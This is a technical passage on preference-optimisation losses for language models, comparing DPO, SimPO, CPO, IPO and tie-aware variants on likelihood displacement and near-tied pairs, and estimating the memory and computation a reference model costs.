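Except for DPO, the figures for rejected responses are the chosen response's change minus the margin. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term on one schedule for all pairs, which helped little here. IPO and Cal-DPO set a target for the margin or the implicit rewards, so they don't keep pushing the responses apart indefinitely. Gate-DPO and Cal-DPO both made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but their margins were little more than half of DPO's. Much of DPO's extra margin came from pushing down responses in general, so a larger margin is not by itself a sign of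 better learning.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, apply a similar idea to models that answer questions about images. They argue that chosen and rejected descriptions share correct words for what is in the picture, and that DPO lowers the probability of these words along with the mistakes. ACPO shrinks the rejected response's term once the pair reaches a target margin proportional to the combined length of the two responses. In their experiments, the chosen response's implicit reward stopped falling.

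### Remedies that act on shared tokens

Another approach makes the gradients less alike by leaving some tokens out of the comparison. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 kinds of token, mostly function words and punctuation, made up 55.1% of all response tokens in HH-RLHF and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. These tokens carried little information about which response was better. A separate reward model agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time when it saw only these tokens, compared with 61.4% when it saw only the remaining ones.

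Saini and colleagues therefore drop frequent tokens from the DPO score but keep them in the text that the model reads. This lowered the average cosine between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses at every training checkpoint they measured. A lower cosine makes both conditions easier to meet, but the relative lengths of the gradients matter too, and the measurement does not show whether the chosen responses became more likely. The method may help least on the most similar pairs. For example, when two maths solutions differ by one digit, many of the tokens they share are numbers and symbols that are too rare in the dataset for the method to drop.

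*GAW-PO* (2026) replaces the fixed list with a weight for each token of the rejected response. DPO penalises all rejected tokens equally, whereas *GAW-PO* can concentrate the penalty on those responsible for the rejection. In principle this suits near-identical pairs better, since the method can avoid penalising a shared token even if it is rare.

### A common explanation for DPO and SimPO

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, seek one explanation for losses with and without a reference model. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between two log-likelihoods and ignores their overall level, so the probability of both responses can drain away to responses outside the dataset. They write that earlier analyses covered only one type of loss or the other, but the gradient conditions of 2024 already applied to both. Their contribution is a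 penalty on the level itself:

λ · (log((p̄w + p̄l)/(p̄w,ref + p̄l,ref)))²

Here p̄ is a response's typical token probability, and the terms marked "ref" come from the reference model. The penalty is zero as long as the sum of the two probabilities stays at its starting value. For a tied pair, widening the margin at a constant sum means raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's by equal amounts, as free logits would.

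On UltraFeedback, the penalty kept the likelihood of chosen responses close to its starting value under both DPO and SimPO. Under SimPO, the likelihood of rejected responses fell much further. But the penalised version of SimPO is no longer reference-free, because it compares the sum with the reference model's.

Im and colleagues also found that displacement is concentrated in a few tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically lost about 10 nats. They suggest that very unlikely tokens dominate the gradient, because its formula divides by the token's probability. But when the gradient is taken with respect to the logits, its norm for a very unlikely token is at most about ten times its norm for a token with a probability of 0.9. That difference could help produce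 outliers, but the other tokens still matter.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the KL penalty used to derive DPO. An f-divergence sums πref · f(t) over all responses, where t is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. Since t log t is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 37%, lowering those responses' probabilities to that fraction of their reference values reduces the penalty. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the best policy under this objective gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its reference probability.

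The theorem shows that the DPO loss permits such a policy, but not that training will reach it. To rule out such a policy, Pipano and colleagues choose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1, where the policy matches the reference model. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces each log-ratio log t in DPO with (log t)/t. They find that SquaredPO reduces displacement on TL;DR.

A likely reason is that SquaredPO's updates weaken much sooner than DPO's. With β = 0.1 and the chosen response unchanged, DPO's weight falls to 0.1 only after the rejected response's log-probability has dropped by 22 nats. SquaredPO reaches the same weight after a drop of 2.3 nats, because dividing by t magnifies the fall. At the first step, however, t is 1 for both responses and the two losses have the same gradient, so SquaredPO does not make the conditions for a small step any easier to meet.

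### Choosing steps by trial

All these methods follow the gradient of a loss without ensuring that the likelihood of each response moves the right way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, test for this directly on near-tied pairs, defined as those whose log-likelihoods under the reference model differ by at most 3 nats. Their method, ComPO, makes up to 1,800 small random changes to the model's last layer. It checks whether each change makes the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, on average over a small batch, then steps in a direction that combines the results.

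On one pair, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with log-likelihoods of −46.76 for the chosen response and −47.41 for the rejected one. In three runs at the larger of two step sizes, the chosen response's log-likelihood rose by 0.01 to 0.03 nats and the rejected response's fell by about 0.11. Both changes were in the intended direction but very small. The update changed only the last layer, not the hidden embeddings, which rules out the mechanism by which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

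## What each loss does when neither response is better

When two responses are equally good, labellers pick each about half the time. These conflicting labels pull the model in opposite directions, and the pair's effect on training depends on where the pulls balance. That point is different for DPO and the contrastive term.

### Where training settles

Call the responses y1 and y2, since either may be labelled the winner, and let p be the chance that a labeller picks y1. The margins Δθ and Δref below are y1's leads over y2. Let z be βΔθ for the contrastive term and β(Δθ − Δref) for DPO. For either loss, the average slope in z is again σ(z) − p, so training settles at z = log(p/(1 − p)). In terms of the policy margin, the resting points are

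contrastive: Δθ = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

DPO: Δθ = Δref + (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

At p = 1/2 the logarithm is zero, so the contrastive term drives the two responses to equal likelihood. DPO instead restores the reference model's likelihood ratio, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The two optima differ by Δref at every value of p, but the difference matters most at p = 1/2, where the labels favour neither response on average and the optimum depends entirely on the choice of loss.

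With β = 0.1 and p = 0.55, the target is a margin of 2 nats. For the contrastive term, this margin is absolute, so y1 becomes about 7.4 times as likely as y2. For DPO, it is relative to the reference model's margin, so a pair with a reference margin of −30 nats settles at −28. Because the formula divides by β, a slight preference can require a large change in likelihood. At β = 0.01, the same 55% preference gives a target of 20 nats, or a likelihood ratio of about half a billion.

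Even when the average slope for a pair is zero, a single label still produces a large slope. The slopes for the two possible labels, σ(z) − 1 and σ(z), always differ by 1, so when both labels are equally likely, the slope from one label has a standard deviation of 0.5 under either loss. Removing the reference model changes the average slope but not this standard deviation.

In the ideal case where the policy can put all its probability on the two responses, CPO's NLL term equals −log σ(Δθ), the contrastive term with β = 1. Like the contrastive term, it then settles at equal likelihood when p is 1/2. At p = 0.55, the full CPO loss with β = 0.1 settles at a margin of about 0.22 nats, rather than the 2 nats the contrastive term would give alone, because the NLL term is much stronger.

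### Equally good answers of different lengths

Suppose two equally good answers have 20 and 60 tokens, and the policy averages −1 nat per token on both. The short answer's total log-probability is then 40 nats higher. With β = 0.1, z is 4 and the contrastive term's expected slope is σ(4) − 0.5 = 0.48, where the maximum is 0.5. The gradient weight is 0.98 when the long answer is labelled as preferred and 0.02 when the short one is.

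On average, training with the reference-free loss therefore makes the long answer more likely relative to the short one until their total log-probabilities match, although neither answer is better. DPO's expected slope is zero at the start because the reference margin is also 40.

Under CPO, the NLL term counteracts the contrastive term's downward effect on the short answer. Averaged over the two labels, the NLL term raises the probability of each answer with a strength of 0.5. The contrastive term adds 0.048 for the long answer and subtracts 0.048 for the short one, so the net effect is upward for both. If an implementation averages the NLL term over tokens, however, its strength falls to 0.025 on the short answer and 0.008 on the long one, and the net effect on the short answer becomes downward, at −0.023.

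SimPO avoids the problem in this example because it compares average log-likelihoods per token, and both answers average −1. Its target margin γ applies to whichever response is labelled the winner, so when both are equally likely to win (p = 1/2), the effects of γ cancel and training settles at equal averages. At other values of p, γ changes the gap at which training settles. With β = 2, γ = 1 and p = 0.55, the response that wins more often ends up ahead by 0.19 nats per token, compared with 0.10 if γ were zero.

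Equally good answers can also differ in average log-probability per token. If the policy averages −0.8 on the long answer and −1 on the short one, SimPO's expected slope is 0.08 with the same settings, and training narrows a difference that has nothing to do with quality. Length normalisation removes only the largest source of unwanted slope. DPO again starts with an expected slope of zero, because subtracting the reference margin removes all of the unwanted slope at the first step.

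### One label per pair

These resting points exist only when a pair has some labels favouring each response. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed win rate is 100% even if the true p is 0.55, and the margin has no resting point. At β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.01 only when the margin reaches 46 nats.

The reference model doesn't prevent this. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that when one response always wins, DPO's ideal policy gives the loser zero probability, however large the coefficient on the KL penalty. They argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because its separate reward model tends to underfit such labels, which keeps the reward gaps finite.

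A network can also average over the labels of different pairs, since all pairs train the same parameters. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a translation model with DPO on clear and nearly tied pairs, each with one label. Over one pass through the data, the margins grew on the clear pairs but hardly improved on the nearly tied ones, probably because the labels on those pairs had too little pattern for the model to learn. Repeated passes over a small dataset would make it easier for the model to memorise each label, and the margins could then grow as the single-label formula predicts.

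### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to stop this growth. For one pair, the loss is

L = (Δθ − Δref − 1/(2τ))²

Here τ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, like β in DPO. The loss is smallest when the relative margin is 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1. Above that value, the slope changes sign and training reduces the margin.

IPO comes from a general objective that maximises the average of a function Ψ of the probability of winning, minus the KL penalty. DPO and RLHF correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which is infinite at p = 1, so no finite penalty can balance it. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, which never exceeds 1.

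When some labels favour one response and some favour the other, the average IPO loss is lowest at a margin of (2p − 1)/(2τ), where p is the fraction of labels favouring the first response. The table compares this margin with the one that minimises the logistic loss, which both DPO and the contrastive term use. Margins are in nats, measured from zero for the contrastive term and from the reference model's margin for DPO and IPO.

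| Chance that y1 wins | Logistic loss, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

With one label per pair, IPO has the same 5-nat target for a near-tie as for an obvious win. A pair whose label is equally likely to go either way should have a relative margin of zero, but its single label sets the target at +5 or −5. IPO therefore limits the error on tied pairs but does not distinguish them from pairs with a clear winner.

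Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses in simulations with three possible responses. When the data ranked all three, DPO put all the probability on the top response at every τ, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. Another of their datasets contains just two labels, one preferring ya to yb and one preferring yb to ya, so the two responses are exactly tied. They report that DPO ignores the reference policy here too. The dataset is probably misprinted, because it cannot produce that result as printed. With a uniform reference, the two labels cancel when ya and yb are equally likely, and neither label affects the third response.

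Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that, even at its target, IPO ranks a pair as labelled only if 1/(2τ) is large enough to overcome any negative reference margin. At τ = 0.1, a pair with a reference margin of −30 reaches its target at −25, so the model still favours the rejected response. This is a drawback when one response is clearly better, but it is harmless for tied pairs, which have no correct order. IPO also leaves likelihood displacement possible. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two likelihoods but not how far each one moves from the reference model.

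### Adding ties to the preference model

A different remedy is to let labellers declare a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model in DPO with two older models that give ties a probability. Write d for the implicit reward gap, β(Δθ − Δref). In the Rao–Kupper model, a response wins only if it beats the other by more than a threshold α:

P(y1 wins) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(d − α) · σ(−d − α)

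The Davidson model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

P(y1 wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) · P(y1 wins)

Chen, Yang and colleagues set α = log 3 and ν = 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time under either model. The training loss is the negative log probability of the labelled outcome. For a clear win, both losses still push d up without limit. For a tie, both push d towards zero, which restores the reference model's likelihood ratio.

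With ν = 1, the Davidson win probability simplifies to σ(d/2)² and the tie probability to 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). The Davidson loss is therefore DPO's loss with β halved, counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win for each response. On a tie, the Rao–Kupper loss has about three times the gradient of the Davidson loss when d is close to zero, and twice the gradient when d is large.

SimPO's loss has the same form as the Rao–Kupper loss for a win, with γ in place of α, but it has no term for ties. Adding the corresponding tie term to the contrastive loss would push the two responses' total likelihoods towards equality, and would have the length problem described above.

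### Results in translation and summarisation

For Chinese–English translation, Chen, Yang and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt, a 7-billion-parameter model. They scored each translation with BLEURT, a neural metric that compares it with a human translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarisation, they trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR. The tied pair for each post was the one that an earlier DPO model separated least. They then used PairRM, a reward model, to compare the new summaries with human ones.

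The table gives each method's best score across several values of β and the lowest KL divergence from the reference model at which the method reached that score.

| Training | BLEURT | KL | Summary win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
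| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

The BLEURT column leaves out one DPO run that scored 67.7 with translations about three times too long. Before preference training, the models scored 61.6 and 37.5%.

In Chinese–English translation, the tie-aware losses matched DPO's best score while staying much closer to the reference model. The summarisation results are noisier, since a win rate based on 256 summaries has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. At similar distances from the reference model, Rao–Kupper had a win rate of 68.0% (KL 12.5), compared with 63.7% (KL 10.0) for DPO on clear pairs.

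The advantage did not carry over to French–English translation, which had only about 800 pairs of each kind. Raising β from 0.3 to 1.2 under Rao–Kupper training lengthened the translations to as much as 1.57 times the expected length. BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation, fell from 36.1 to 24.4. Ordinary DPO with tied pairs reached a BLEU of 39.1 at β = 1.2, with a smaller KL divergence.

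Adding ties to ordinary DPO also kept the policy closer to the reference model. In the Chinese–English runs at β = 0.7, the KL divergence fell from 44.1 to 13.3. Chen, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the tied pairs, which now make up half the data and push the policy towards the reference model's likelihood ratio. With a contrastive term, the same pairs would push the policy towards giving both responses equal likelihood, so there is no reason to expect them to keep it near its starting point.

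A policy trained only on clear pairs can strongly favour one of two equally good translations. After DPO on clear pairs alone at β = 1, the relative margins on new tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 7.9 nats. The standard deviation was 2.7 nats after DPO with ties, 2.4 with the Davidson loss and 1.7 with Rao–Kupper.

To check whether the labels on tied summaries were close to random, Chen, Yang and colleagues reversed the label on every tied pair and repeated DPO at β = 0.3. The win rate was 60.9% with the reversed labels and 58.6% with the originals, a difference within sampling error. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses, which do not depend on the order of a tied pair, reached 68.0% and 68.8% on the same data.

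The published version of the paper (2025) also reports gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's presentation slides, a tie in the maths data was a random pair of solutions to a problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts. For translation, Chen and colleagues used the preference data built for CPO and counted a pair as tied when metrics ranked its responses differently. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also replaces two-way labels with three-way ones, because Bradley–Terry handles frequent ties and inconsistent labels poorly.

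### Ties as a correction for spurious features

Labels can favour traits such as length or flattery that are not part of quality. A policy may learn these spurious features, and more data with the same bias will not remove them. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, correct for this with artificial ties. They rewrite a preferred response so that the spurious feature changes and the substance stays roughly the same, then treat the two versions as equally good. For a tie with implicit reward gap m, the DPO loss averaged over both label orders is

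−½ (log σ(m) + log σ(−m))

They analyse a log-linear policy, in which each log-likelihood is a weighted sum of features, up to a normalising constant. The gradient with respect to the weights on spurious features is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · δ

where δ is the difference between the two versions in those features. The factor ½ tanh(m/2) equals σ(m) − ½, the expected slope for any coin-flip pair. It is 0.48 at m = 4 and zero at m = 0, so a tie on which the policy is already indifferent teaches it nothing. At DPO's first step every m is zero, and ties have no average effect until ordinary pairs have made the policy favour one version.

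The zero applies only to the average over both orders. Moya and colleagues train on one randomly chosen order for each tie they select, so a tie at m = 0 has a weight of 0.5 in a random direction. Such ties add noise but no correction on average, which is another reason to avoid them.

To choose useful ties, Moya and colleagues first train a policy on the ordinary pairs and then measure m for each candidate tie. They prove that, if the feature differences follow a suitable Gaussian distribution, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with m = 4 therefore has about eight times the expected benefit of one with m = 1. An individual tie can still increase reliance on a spurious feature, because features interact when the policy adjusts to that tie. In tests on log-linear models, neural networks and language models, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features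 about as much as a larger number of random ties.

The method needs the reference model to define indifference. Under the contrastive term, m would be βΔθ, and the log-probabilities of a concise answer and a padded version could differ by 40 nats before any preference training. Training on ties meant to weaken a preference for length would then start by making the padded version more likely.

### Targets that grow with the reward gap

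If the difference in quality is known, it can set the resting point directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. They train neural solvers for tasks such as choosing which customers a vehicle should visit, where a program can calculate the exact reward of every solution. Their loss has no reference model. With β for the scale and Δ for the better solution's lead in length-adjusted log-likelihood, it is

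L = −ω log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ)

ω = 1 + λ · (reward gap / average reward gap in the batch)

The second term of the loss acts as a label in the opposite direction, so each pair behaves as if the better solution won with probability ω/(1 + ω). The loss settles at

Δ = (1/β) log ω

With the paper's settings of β = 0.05 and λ = 1, an average reward gap gives a target of 13.9 nats, a gap one tenth as large gives 1.9, and an exact tie gives zero. The loss therefore has a finite minimiser, which it lacks when each pair has a single hard label.

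Zhang and colleagues motivate the new loss with an example of two pairs. The first has a reward gap of 10 and is almost tied in likelihood. The second has a reward gap of only 0.01, but its better solution trails by 50 nats. An ordinary contrastive loss gives the first pair a weight of 0.50 and the second 0.92, so the pair with the trivial reward difference counts for more. If these two pairs made up the whole batch, the new loss would give them weights of 1.00 and 0.85. The pair nearly tied in reward still gets a large weight at first, because its solutions are far from equally likely, but the loss stops raising the better solution's relative likelihood almost as soon as the two are equally likely.

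Equal likelihood is again a doubtful target when solutions differ in length. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing each log-likelihood by the number of steps raised to the power 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the task. For the answers of 20 and 60 tokens, this would shrink the 40-nat gap to about 9 nats with an exponent of 0.3, or 25 nats with 0.1.

On routes with 100 locations, their solver barely improved on one trained with the ordinary preference loss: its average reward was 33.29, compared with 33.26. On routes with 500 locations, without further training, their solver's reward was 74.9 and the other's was 35.7. The two solvers had nearly equal costs in a related 500-location task with random prizes. Exact rewards are rarely available in language-model training. A reward model's scores could replace them, but on a nearly tied pair even a small scoring error can make the worse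 response score higher.

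## What a reference model costs in memory and computation

Xu and colleagues give two practical reasons for dropping the reference model. They write that DPO needs twice the memory, because it stores two models, and twice the processing time, because it runs both. They don't measure either in the main text of their paper. Two models do have twice as many weights as one, and running both doubles the forward computation. But most of the memory and computation in full training goes to computing gradients and updating weights, which isn't done for the reference model.

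### Full training of a 7-billion-parameter model

A common setup combines the Adam optimiser with mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. It takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, so that rounding does not wipe out small updates
- 8 bytes for the two running averages that Adam keeps of past gradients and their squares

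Training a model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB of memory. A frozen reference model needs only its 16-bit weights, which take 14 GB, so it increases memory use by an eighth.

The policy also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for computing gradients. The reference model doesn't have to save any. The sample code in Hugging Face's *Training customization*, for instance, runs it with gradient tracking off. The more memory the policy's activations take, the smaller the reference weights' share of the total.

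For a model with N parameters, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass takes about 4N, because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights. A training step without a reference model therefore takes about 6N operations per token. The reference model's forward pass adds 2N, or a third, so removing it from DPO reduces the computation by a quarter.

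The saving is smaller with gradient checkpointing, which Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* turns on by default. It saves memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass, which adds roughly 2N operations. The policy's step then takes 8N operations, and removing the reference model saves a fifth of the total.

Hong and colleagues point out that DPO runs four forward passes per pair and ORPO only two. Both also need two backward passes, each of which takes as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to eight forward passes for DPO and six for ORPO. CPO also needs six, because its NLL term reuses the log-likelihood already computed for the contrastive term.

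ORPO can save more if it also replaces supervised fine-tuning. Suppose both responses have the same length, and developers would otherwise fine-tune on the chosen responses for one epoch and then run DPO for one epoch. Without gradient checkpointing, those two stages require computation equivalent to 11 forward passes per pair, compared with 6 for one epoch of ORPO. Most of that saving comes from skipping the fine-tuning stage.

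### Measured savings

Measured training times agree with these estimates. Meng and colleagues trained a model based on Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs, and SimPO took roughly 20% less time than a standard implementation of DPO. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four A100 GPUs took 4 hours 20 minutes with DPO and 3 hours 11 minutes with SimPO, a saving of 27%. Both savings are below the 50% that would be expected if the reference model doubled the training time.

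SimPO also lowered peak memory per GPU by about 10% in Meng and colleagues' runs. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* reports 77 GB for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO in what appears to be the same setup, so these figures probably come from the same measurement.

The weights alone do not explain this 8 GB difference. A 16-bit copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB per GPU if each GPU holds all of it, or 2 GB per GPU if eight GPUs share it equally. Some of the difference may come from temporary results of the reference model's forward pass, likely the logits, because a model produces one for every token in its vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the 32-bit logits for 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens take 8.4 GB. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) notes that stored logits can dominate memory use when the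 vocabulary is large.

Meng and colleagues add in a footnote that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if it ran the reference model's forward passes separately from training. They write that this was not standard practice in 2024.

### Training with low-rank adapters

The memory claim is closer to the truth for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the kind of training that Xu and colleagues used. LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter is a product of two thin matrices, BA, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 contains about 164,000. Xu and colleagues trained 12 million adapter parameters on a 13-billion-parameter model.

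Adapter training needs gradients and Adam's running averages only for the adapter, which takes about 0.2 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen weights take 26 GB in 16-bit precision, so loading a separate reference model adds another 26 GB and nearly doubles the total.

The computation also changes. The backward pass still has to carry gradients through the frozen layers to reach the adapters, but it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. This reduces its cost from 4N to about 2N and the whole step to 4N, so the reference model's 2N adds half. The table gives the totals before activations:

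| Training method | Quantity | No reference model | Separate reference model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 7 billion parameters | Memory | 112 GB | 126 GB | 12.5% |
| Full | Operations per token | 6N | 8N | 33% |
| Full, with checkpointing | Operations per token | 8N | 10N | 25% |
| LoRA, 13 billion parameters | Memory | 26.2 GB | 52.2 GB | 99% |
| LoRA | Operations per token | 4N | 6N | 50% |
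| LoRA, with checkpointing | Operations per token | 6N | 8N | 33% |

"Twice the memory" is accurate for LoRA with a separate reference model, but processing time does not double in any of these cases. LoRA is also the setting where a separate copy is easiest to avoid.

### Switching the adapter off

A LoRA model already contains its frozen starting weights, so disabling the adapter recovers the starting model. This model can score both responses before the adapter is switched back on. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* documentation describes a function for this and lists DPO as a use. The method saves memory by avoiding a second set of weights, but it still requires the computation for an extra forward pass.

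Switching off the adapter to obtain the reference model works only if the frozen weights are the intended reference. If supervised fine-tuning also used an adapter, and DPO continues to train that same adapter, switching it off recovers the model from before fine-tuning. The policy would then start with a nonzero relative margin on most pairs, and DPO would compare it with the wrong model throughout training.

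An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes two efficient ways to provide the reference model. The first is to merge the fine-tuned adapter into the frozen weights and train a new adapter on top. If those weights are in 4-bit precision, the recommended procedure converts them to higher precision before merging, so developers must either compress the merged model again or accept higher memory use. The second is to load the fine-tuned adapter twice, train one copy and keep the other frozen as the reference.

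Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, which had already been fine-tuned with LoRA. If DPO continued training the same adapter, it would need a frozen copy of the starting adapter for the reference model. With 12 million parameters, that copy would take about 24 MB in 16-bit precision, roughly a thousandth of the memory for a second full model.

### Storing the reference log-likelihoods

If the dataset and reference model are fixed, developers can compute each response's reference log-likelihood once, save it and train without the reference model in memory. DPO uses only two of these values per pair, so the values for 100,000 pairs fit in less than a megabyte.

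When the reference model is the starting checkpoint, the scoring pass does not need a second model either, because the policy can score the dataset before its first update. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes this procedure in open-instruct, the training code of the research institute Ai2.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports using stored scores to train a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO. Its developers also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the model separately, whereas the standard implementation combines them into one larger batch. In a check on a Llama 3.1 model, the two changes together reduced peak memory and left the training loss nearly unchanged.

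Storing the scores saves computation only when training uses them more than once. Over E epochs of full training without checkpointing, each token of data takes 8EN operations with a live reference model, (6E + 2)N with stored scores and 6EN with no reference model. For a single epoch, stored scores save no operations. For three epochs, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, the totals are 24N, 20N and 18N, so storing the scores cuts the reference model's overhead from 33% to 11%. The scores do not depend on β or the learning rate, so a search over these settings can also reuse them, and the computation they add per run soon becomes negligible.

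The scoring pass may run faster than its operation count suggests because it stores no activations, which leaves memory for larger batches. Hugging Face provides a separate batch-size setting for this pass.

Stored scores have several limitations:

- **New responses.** If the policy generates new responses during training, nobody can score them in advance. They need a reference model at that point, although a LoRA model can still switch its adapter off.
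- **A changing reference.** Each time TR-DPO updates the reference model, the old scores become wrong. By default, Hugging Face's version makes an update every 512 steps, setting the reference weights to 60% of the policy's and 40% of the old reference model's.
- **Changed inputs.** A different prompt template or maximum length changes the text that the model scores, so the scores have to be recomputed.
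- **Losses that need more than a total.** A loss that weights individual tokens needs a score for each one. At 600 tokens per pair, 100,000 pairs need about 240 MB, which is still small. A loss that uses the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary would need about 31 TB with 128,000 tokens.

Reference scores can in principle be stored even if the reference model is updated during training. After each update, the new reference model could score the pairs for the next 512 steps and then be removed from GPU memory. But Hugging Face's trainer does not allow stored scores and reference updates in the same run. It also doesn't support stored scores with streamed datasets or with Liger Kernel, a set of optimised GPU routines. According to Hugging Face, Liger cuts memory use in language-model training by 60%, so a developer who has to choose between stored scores and Liger may save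 more memory by keeping the reference model and using Liger.

The option to store scores is off by default, so CPO's measured saving is larger against DPO in its default configuration than against DPO with stored scores.

### Sharding, offloading and compression

When the reference model has to stay available, developers can still reduce its GPU memory use by sharding, which divides a model's weights among several GPUs that exchange the pieces as they compute. Full training of a 7-billion-parameter policy takes 112 GB, or 14 GB per GPU when spread over eight GPUs, and a sharded reference model adds 1.75 GB to each. If developers mistakenly leave the reference model unsharded, each GPU holds a complete 14 GB copy, which doubles the memory per GPU for weights and optimiser data even in full training.

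Sharding adds communication time, because the GPUs must gather the reference weights for every forward pass. Offloading also adds time, because it keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and copies them to the GPU when needed. At 25 GB per second, copying 14 GB takes about 0.56 seconds. A GPU that sustains 150 trillion operations per second needs only 0.09 seconds to score a pair with 1,000 tokens in total, so copying the weights for each pair would take most of the time. Scoring 128 such pairs at once takes 12 seconds, so the copying time is then minor.

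Sharding and offloading both work when the responses are new or the reference model changes, unlike stored scores. Neither removes the extra forward pass.

Compressing the reference model also saves memory. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to load it in 8-bit precision, which reduces the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 GB to about 7 GB. The compressed model no longer exactly matches the policy at the start of training, so the relative margins are slightly off zero. At β = 0.1, an error of 1 nat barely changes a pair's starting weight, but errors that grow with response length could systematically favour long or short responses.

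### Costs that remain without a reference model

Some of DPO's memory use and computation comes from processing two responses for every prompt, which CPO also does. *TeleBoost* (2026), which applies DPO to video generation, identifies high peak memory during the backward pass as a bottleneck and proposes handling the two responses' gradients separately.

Both pairwise losses allow the two responses to be processed separately, because each response affects the other's gradient only through the gradient weight w. Once w is known, a program can run the backward pass for one response, free its activations and then process the other. This repeats some forward computation, since finding w requires both log-likelihoods first. CPO can use the same method because its NLL term involves only the chosen response.

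*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* notes that a model also processes the prompt twice for each pair unless the software shares the result. With a 1,000-token prompt and two 200-token responses, sharing it would cut the number of processed tokens from 2,400 to 1,400. This 42% reduction is larger than the 25% that full training saves by dropping the reference model. The benefit is much smaller when prompts are short and responses are long.

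*Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* omits randomly chosen parts of DPO's computation. It reports training 1.4 times as fast (29% less time), with slightly lower average accuracy. Developers can therefore keep DPO and save about as much training time as they would by switching to a reference-free loss.

### When the saving decides the choice

Model size alone rarely rules out using a reference model. In LoRA training with 16-bit weights, one 80 GB GPU can hold one copy of a model with up to about 40 billion parameters, or two copies of a model with up to about 20 billion, ignoring activations. Between those sizes, a separate reference model would not fit, but switching adapters lets one copy of the base weights serve as both models.

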